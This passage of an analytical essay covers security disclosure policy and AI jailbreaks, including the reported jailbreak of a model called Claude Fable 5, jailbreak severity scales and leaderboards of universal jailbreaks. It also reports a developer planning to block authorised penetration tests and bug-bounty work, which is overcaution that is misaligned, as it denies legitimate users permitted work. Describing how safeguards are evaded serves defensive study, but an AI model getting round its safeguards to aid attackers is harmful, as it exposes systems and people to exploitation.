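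The blog then uses a statistical model to account for severity and concludes that patches take 35% longer after a private report, but the model's coefficients seem to show the opposite. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a faster repair. Severe flaws and open-source software both have positive coefficients, which fits this reading, since one would expect both to be patched faster. On that reading, vendors patched privately reported flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate for publicly disclosed flaws in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002, but only 0.7 times in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly. The 137% estimate comes from a different analysis, so these problems don't refute it, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on one number from the early 2000s.

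### Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero gives every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so its records show how vendors behave when they know that publication is coming. The team used to publish a flaw as soon as the vendor had fixed it. Later, according to Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak*, the team began waiting the full 90 days even if the patch came early, so that vendors would test their patches properly. Rushing a patch can cause new problems. One study, cited in *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), suggested that over 10% of security patches had bugs of their own.

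Willis (2021) announced Project Zero's current "90+30" rule. If the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details immediately.

The rule has a few exceptions. A vendor that has nearly finished a fix can have another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with three days' grace. The vendor and the team can also agree to publish early. Longer extensions are rare, and Google Project Zero (2019) lists only 10 in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

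Vendors have become faster at patching flaws under this system. Schoen (2022) reports that they took an average of 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average* adds that vendors patched 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, and that about 5% missed both the deadline and the grace period.

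It is hard to know how much Project Zero's deadline sped up repairs, because the team has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Automatic updates and bug bounties also spread during the same years. The team's best evidence is that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product, but that vendor could have improved for other reasons.

Vendors have met the 90-day deadline less often in 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table updated on 3 November, lists 46 reports from the year that were at least 90 days old. Vendors resolved 37 of them (80%) within 90 days and three more within the next 14, bringing the total to 87%. Google had claimed a rate of 97.7% when it started waiting the full 90 days. The other six flaws were overdue and unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

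### Announcing that a flaw exists

The table comes from a trial that began in July 2025. Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. It publishes no technical details at that stage.

Willis (2025) explains that a vendor's patch often doesn't reach users directly. For example, after a chip company fixes a driver, the phone makers that use the chip must add the fix to their own software before customers can install it. He calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hopes that early notice will lead phone makers to ask the chip company about upcoming fixes. The gap is hard to measure because only 11 of the 57 resolved reports in the 2026 table have a date on which the fix is known to have reached a user's device.

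Willis denies that the notices help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". A commenter in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a forum discussion of the change, disagreed about small open-source projects. Such a project may make fewer than ten changes that could affect security in 90 days. Anyone who knows that a repair is due can watch for the change that contains it and start writing an exploit before most users have the new version.

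Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that a notice without an indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that about half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products, which is a fair answer as long as Google keeps listing its own flaws.

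The trial has no comparison group either, so the table can't show whether early notice makes anyone faster.

### Attacks after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks using 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, set up to record attacks. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for attempts to use them, during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, each flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. They found attempts to use only 44 of the flaws.

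The results depend heavily on the method. The figures below are changes in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a flaw without a patch | Patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time, compared between groups of flaws | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patch | Sharp rise | About −31 |

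Publication increases attacks according to all three methods, but their results differ on whether a patch then reduces them. The last figure is also hard to believe, since the average flaw drew less than one attack per computer per day at every stage. With only 44 attacked flaws, a few busy weeks can change the result. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, that honeypots probably attract too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones, and that they counted attempts rather than damage.

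Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, had much more data, with records of the files that 11 million real computers had downloaded. They started with flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that used them, and looked for earlier appearances of those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, between 2008 and 2011. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted about two and a half years.

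After disclosure, attacks using these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Most of the secret attacks before disclosure had hit very few computers, so even a modest outbreak afterwards would be a large multiple. Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, was one of the exceptions that spread more widely. A few secret attacks can also matter more than thousands of clumsy ones.

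All 18 flaws eventually came to light, so the study can't show how long attackers use flaws that nobody ever discloses. The 312 days still count against secrecy, because users had almost no defence during that time.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 paper, comes closest to comparing disclosure policies. It compares flaws published in full with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. But according to a summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks didn't change. Attackers were more active early on and stopped sooner, which is worse for owners who patch slowly and may be better for those who would never have patched.

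### Separating publication from the patch

To measure the effect of publication, a researcher has to compare flaws that differ only in whether they were public. In the honeypot study, about 160 of the 328 flaws became public on the same day as their patch. If attacks on those flaws rise the following week, the cause could be the announcement, the patch, or both.

Flaws published without a patch were first attacked after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days for flaws published with one. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers write exploits, which is plausible because a patch shows where the flaw was. But vendors may also be quicker to patch popular products, which attract attackers anyway.

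Vendors also sometimes disclose a flaw because they have noticed attacks on it. In those cases, the attacks might have grown even without disclosure, as more criminals obtained the same tool.

A coordinator could reduce these problems by assigning deadlines partly at random. CERT/CC, for example, could exclude emergencies, give some vendors 35 days and others 55, and later compare repairs and attacks between the two groups. Neither group would fare much worse than under the present 45-day deadline.

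Taken at face value, the two Carnegie Mellon studies slightly favour publication. If a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw, publication would cut that to about 31 days, and the average first attack would come on day 40, nine days after the patch. But many attacks come earlier than the average, and owners don't install a patch on the day it appears. The 40-day figure also dates from a time when writing an exploit usually took an expert days or weeks.

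### React2Shell

React2Shell was a flaw in React, the website toolkit that Anand later used for his 30-minute exploit. Anyone who could reach an affected website could run commands on its server without logging in. Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately to Meta, which created React.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Davidson reports the flaw |
| 1 December | The maintainers have a fix and begin preparing hosting companies |
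| 3 December | They release the patch and announce the flaw; attackers start trying to use it within hours |
| 4 December | A working exploit becomes public |
| 5 December | The American cyber agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of those under attack |

The maintainers released a patch four days after the report, without being threatened with publication. Publicity could hardly have made them faster. The delay that mattered was between the patch's release and its installation on each website, and attackers took advantage of it almost immediately.

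The first attempts also came before the working exploit was published. Amazon's security staff saw groups linked to China trying to use the flaw within hours of its announcement. Early on 4 December, they watched one attacker spend nearly an hour sending variations of an attack to a server and adjusting them. So withholding the exploit wouldn't have prevented attempts by capable attackers.

Withholding the reliable exploit might still have prevented some successful attacks. Much of the exploit code that circulated in the first day didn't work, though some attackers used it anyway. Once a reliable version was available, attackers who couldn't have fixed the faulty code no longer needed to. The patch, the announcement and the exploit came so close together that nobody can say how many break-ins each one caused.

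### Should anyone publish the exploit?

The non-working code could also mislead defenders. Davidson warned that an owner who tried it on a vulnerable website would see nothing happen and might conclude that the site was safe. A working exploit gives the owner a reliable test before and after patching, and helps antivirus companies and filter makers recognise the attack. Supporters of publication add that skilled attackers can work out an exploit from the patch, so withholding it mainly handicaps people with less time and skill.

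But owners don't need a complete attack to test a website, because a harmless check can detect the flaw without running any commands. Makers of filters can receive the exploit privately. The point about skilled attackers also leaves out Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which a ready-made exploit widens.

How long to wait before publishing an exploit depends on how quickly owners install the patch. If half of the remaining owners install it each week, about 91% of systems would still be vulnerable one day after the patch is released, and about 5% after 30 days. Project Zero's 30-day wait makes good sense on those figures. It makes less sense for phones that have not received the fix, and for owners who won't act until they see proof that an attack works.

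It therefore seems right to wait a few weeks before publishing most exploits, but to release a harmless test on the first day. Publishing the exploit on the first day is easier to defend if attackers already have a reliable one, because they then gain little from it. It is also easier to defend if the vendor denies that the flaw is real, as Microsoft did over its passwords in 1997.

### The missing figures for AI

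There seems to be no comparable study of AI models, and nobody has published repair times for a large set of jailbreaks, with private reports separated from public ones. The known cases are too few and too different to compare. For example, after private reports, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day and xAI sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply, but only the report to xAI concerned a jailbreak.

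Developers of hosted models could answer this question better than software companies could. They can change a filter on their own servers without distributing a patch that attackers can study, which largely removes one of the main difficulties with software. They also receive every jailbreak attempt, so they could count how many accounts tried a technique in the month before a researcher published it and in the month after. Arora and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent change in attacks on software from 14 honeypots. Nobody has such records for open-weight models.

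For each family of jailbreaks, a developer would have to release:

- the date of the first report, whether it was private or public, and the date of any later publication;
- a severity grade, ideally from someone outside the company;
- the date of the first repair, and how often the jailbreak and its variations worked before and after it;
- the number of accounts that tried the technique each week, from before publication until well after the repair;
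- the change in how often the model refused harmless requests.

A developer worried about drawing attention to an unrepaired weakness could wait a few months before publishing the figures. Each entry needs only a little information, as Project Zero's table shows.

If publication doubled the rate at which developers repair jailbreaks, a comparison of only about 65 repaired jailbreak families, split evenly between private and public reports, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. This assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. They probably wouldn't be, because careful researchers are likely to report the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. An analyst could use the severity grades to correct for part of that difference.

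## How much does one jailbreak give an attacker? The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict two AI models, and their developer then switched both off for all customers worldwide. The government and the developer had no agreed way to assess how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing capable models with chosen defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone else, and at launch described it as a model in the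 same class as Mythos 5 that it had made safe for general use.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. After learning of Amazon's report, the government applied export controls to both models on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

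By 15 June, Infosecurity Magazine was reporting that cybersecurity experts wanted the government to lift the ban. One of its reporters, Poireault (2026), later wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a new filter.

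Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, to organisations the government had approved. This suggests that officials worried mostly about who could use the underlying model's hacking skills. If so, their alarm at the jailbreak makes sense. The two models differed only in their safeguards, so anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's would have had Mythos 5 without approval. Officials also had reason to take those skills seriously. The technology news site Techzine quotes a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency in hours rather than weeks.

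### What the jailbreak added

Anthropic replied that Amazon's jailbreak had not given access to those skills. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it named could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

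Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is an open-weight model. A criminal could already run a copy at home, where no government order or filter could stop them. If Kimi K2.7 can do everything Amazon got Fable 5 to do, suspending Fable 5 took none of those abilities away from that criminal. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the same test to publications when they asked what attackers would have learned anyway.

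Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because its best public model was unavailable until the government was satisfied. Its post also leaves out details that could change the conclusion, including how often each model succeeded, how many attempts it had and how much help it received. Finding a flaw is much easier in a short piece of code that somebody has already picked out than in a large program. If the weaker models were given the short piece and Fable 5 had searched the whole program, the comparison would understate Fable 5's advantage.

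The tests also measured only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and their method may be capable of more. Anthropic says that the technique unlocked only one borderline kind of behaviour and no abilities unique to the Mythos class, but confirming this would require further attempts with the same technique.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the American response outsized, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is useful support, but it comes through Anthropic, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than what this one jailbreak could do.

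### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor depends partly on how it sets its filters, which it calls classifiers. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic has them block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin works, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score 70 or more. If it blocks everything from 70 upwards, a user can get a harmful request through by disguising it enough to lower its score by a few points. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise fails for harmful requests and works only for requests that scored slightly over 40, which were probably harmless.

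Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the margin but doesn't reach the harmful zone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. Like Google, it doubts that anyone can prevent jailbreaks completely.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, filters did somewhat worse against altered versions of the attacks they had learned.

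Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how much more often. When a request is flagged, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so unless that model's own safeguards block the request, the user may get much the same help. This reduces the inconvenience to programmers, but it also makes it unclear what the classifier protects against.

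The classifiers also affect people who look for weaknesses professionally. In a later post, Anthropic says it intends Fable 5 to block work including authorised break-in tests, bug bounty work and writing exploits until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. It intends to allow security courses, awareness training and questions about past flaws, but a researcher who wants to demonstrate a new flaw will probably have to use something else.

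### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic complained that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early draft it published, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

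- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The first score, capability gain, concerns hacking skill, and the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill with language models. Capability gain is high if the model's answers would speed up an expert hacker, and lower if the model produces fifty supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real. A jailbreak that produces superb attack code can still score low on ease if only a very skilled user can make it work.

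If capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and give the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, they add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it because one of the model's answers is dangerous on its own, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the result would have been severe. The same finding today would represent zero gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

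If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were fair, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero for gain and be rated CJS-0. The government could fairly object that Anthropic proposed the scale after the suspension, and that the scale supports what Anthropic had already argued. Techzine accepts that these factors are worth measuring, but worries that a company that writes the industry's rules can use them to lock in its advantage. It also doubts that Chinese developers would follow an American framework.

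### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credited this industry body with helping developers share jailbreaks. The new draft has a broader base than Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI, which Techzine had pointed out was missing from Anthropic's list of partners, founded the Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's proposal strikingly similar but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

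This framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Each one gets four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. According to Tom's Hardware, the lowest and highest scores mean roughly the following.

| | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
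| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Knowledgeable people must steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the scores to produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets a minimum and maximum for the other scores. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to use.

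Two invented examples show how much jailbreaks can differ. The first gets a model to check one old version of a shop's website software for flaws that a free scanner already reports. It works on nothing else, but it is posted on a public forum and a beginner can use it with a single message. The second removes nearly all of a model's cyber safeguards, so a beginner can have the model search for unknown flaws or write malicious software. Its finder used a very expensive automated search and has told only the developer.

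| | First jailbreak | Second, kept private | Second, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The first jailbreak gets half the available points for being easy to find and use, but its zero for gain keeps it at the lowest rating. The Forum doesn't regard such a jailbreak as harmless, and expects developers to deal with it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

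Posting the second jailbreak online adds three points to its rating and takes it to the maximum, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Posting the first would not raise its rating, because the ceiling limits it. The rules therefore support a fairly sensible disclosure policy in which people can discuss trivial jailbreaks freely and are careful with the details of serious ones.

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak reported responsibly may therefore receive a lower grade than the same jailbreak posted on social media, and a developer that fixes the highest-graded jailbreaks first would respond sooner to the researcher who posted it. A developer could avoid this by recording two grades, one for the present and one for what would happen if the technique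 leaked.

### What other scales measure

The Forum modelled its ratings loosely on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreak scoring with two decades of CVSS and with two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. In software, CVSS is mainly used to grade how bad a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. A single total for jailbreaks has to do all three jobs. A jailbreak that scores 3, 3, 0 and 0 has the same simple total as one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 2, but the first is severe and obscure while the second is mild and popular, and a developer might want to treat them quite differently. Publishing all four scores along with the final rating would help.

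Microsoft, another of the Forum's founders, puts more emphasis on consequences. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it thinks people should judge an incident by effects such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. That works well for a company investigating an attack on its own systems, but is less useful to a developer who has just received a report and has to act before there are any consequences.

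0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses another scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10. The number of vendors and models affected makes up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30%, and the danger of the answers 30%. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor's models and on every subject would get 7 points from the first two factors alone. The Forum might give the same jailbreak its lowest rating if the answers added nothing to what existing tools provide.

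The Forum's approach is better for deciding whether to restrict a model, because it measures what attackers would gain. But none of its four scores reflects how many developers' models share a weakness, which a finder or coordination centre needs to know to decide whom to tell. 0DIN's scale is more useful for that purpose.

### Can developers grade their own models?

A published scale partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about private rubrics, because researchers can point to the score that seems wrong. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level also prevents one obvious abuse. But a developer that wants a low grade can still give a zero for capability gain at the start.

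That score is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can search the web to see whether a technique is public. To check the gain, outsiders have to know what the jailbroken model produced and then try to get the same result from other tools. For Amazon's jailbreak, they would need to see the software flaws in the report. Once the software's owners had repaired those flaws, Anthropic could give the list of flaws and its test settings to an independent team, which could repeat the comparison without publishing the jailbreak.

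There is some outside evidence about Fable 5. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

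| | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI's results support Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI published them on 29 July, after the new filter was introduced, so they don't directly test the safeguards that Amazon got past. They also don't rule out rare successes, because even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI calls the standard it published with these results a floor, and an attacker with a new technique might do better.

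The argument over severity won't end with Fable 5, as Google's response shows. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He is right in principle. FAR.AI measured how many requests each attack unlocked, and a model's answer to a forbidden question may contain only information found in any textbook. But hundreds of attacks that each unlock most of an area are hard to dismiss without evidence about the answers. Google could provide that evidence by having an independent reviewer score a sample of the answers for how much they would help an attacker.

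Measuring gain against existing tools is also a problem because those tools include rival models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. A jailbreak that helps with this attack adds little if criminals can buy one on the black market or use another model with fewer safeguards. If Grok 4.5 costs $58 to jailbreak, a developer could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing wherever Grok 4.5 is equally capable. Every developer could then cite a competitor's weakness as a reason not to fix its own. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to the same reasoning when researchers justified a risky paper by saying that someone else would publish it.

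One remedy would be to treat the two kinds of rival differently. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K2.7, so it makes sense to count its capabilities as permanently available. But a developer can still reduce a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers. Assessors could leave such weaknesses out of the comparison, or at least give the developer a deadline to deal with them.

Government testers could provide a second opinion. Anthropic has promised to give them earlier access to models that significantly extend what AI can do in areas relevant to national security. It has also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks and let them independently test the safeguards it builds in response. This would have been useful in June, when officials apparently had a worrying report and no agreed way to judge it. The promises help customers and independent researchers less, because they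 would still depend on what Anthropic and the government chose to publish.

### Reporting a jailbreak after the ban

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its no-NDA channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. If Anthropic confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers are using to devastate a power grid or banks, it will immediately begin introducing temporary defences.

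By then, some people had become more cautious about publishing. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who usually publishes jailbreaks, withheld one in July for fear that governments would impose more bans. That fear applies even to a jailbreak that is useless to criminals. Withholding the jailbreak deprived users of a warning and made nobody safer if it was minor, but keeping it from the public was sensible if it was serious and the developer heard about it.

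A researcher who thinks that any bypass could get a model used by millions shut down has a reason to tell nobody, including the developer and the government. Reporting privately wouldn't entirely remove this fear, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Amazon had published its method before the government acted. Officials could reduce the fear by announcing in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before they will consider restricting a model, and who will score its severity. Researchers could then report the many minor jailbreaks without worrying that the model might be shut down for everyone.

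## Should capable models go to chosen defenders first?

The American government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, so approved organisations got the stronger hacking tool while everyone else waited. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. In 2019, OpenAI also held back a language model because it feared misuse, though that model looks harmless today.

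### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could turn a sentence or two into several paragraphs of passable news or fiction. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only the smallest version. Some researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between.

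| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI also lent the larger versions to a few outside groups that studied misuse and detection, so chosen defenders went first then too.

The delay could only work if nobody else built the same thing. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that other people could easily do the same, and that such models were the best means of countering machine-written text. They had adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator, so one group's open release made it easier to get around another developer's restriction. Grover's makers had given similar reasons for releasing it, and it detected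 its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had noticed people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The staged release probably doesn't deserve much credit for the apparent lack of misuse. The Brown copy had been public for more than ten weeks, so anyone who wanted a model of that size could already get one. It seems more likely that GPT-2 wasn't much use to a propagandist who could hire writers.

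The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, as saying in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. For several years, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release, later co-founded Anthropic.

### What Mythos Preview could do

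OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were mostly predictions, while Anthropic could point to flaws its model had already found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic says the maintainers have since patched both.

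Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was probably more worrying. Anthropic gave it and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of one.

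The company ran these tests itself, but outsiders had some similar results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

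Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch a "fantastic PR move" and said it was simply not true that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He gives no figures, but Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and can't exploit flaws as well as Mythos can. Anthropic had a reason to stress Mythos's lead in April and a reason to stress how much weaker models could do in June, when it wanted to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor. The two claims can both be true if Mythos's advantage is mainly in hard targets and in turning flaws into attacks.

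### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model. Partners search their own software and repair the flaws they find. Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

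Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, for a total of about 200. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, because a repair to Linux or an iPhone also protects people outside the project.

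Anthropic generally publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Before then, it posts a hash, a short code calculated from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but outsiders can later check that the published details match it, so Anthropic can't quietly change its claims. Outsiders can't tell whether a finding is real before publication, however.

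### Found, reported and repaired

After about a month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these the partners had repaired, but it publishes better figures for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first open-source count with a mailing list for maintainers in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

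| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. They may also undercount patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

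Most candidate flaws never reach a maintainer because people have to check them first. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% as real, including some that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers also received more than 3,000 reports that had skipped this review and may include false alarms.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has checked these claims since April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them, which is a drawback of holding findings for review.

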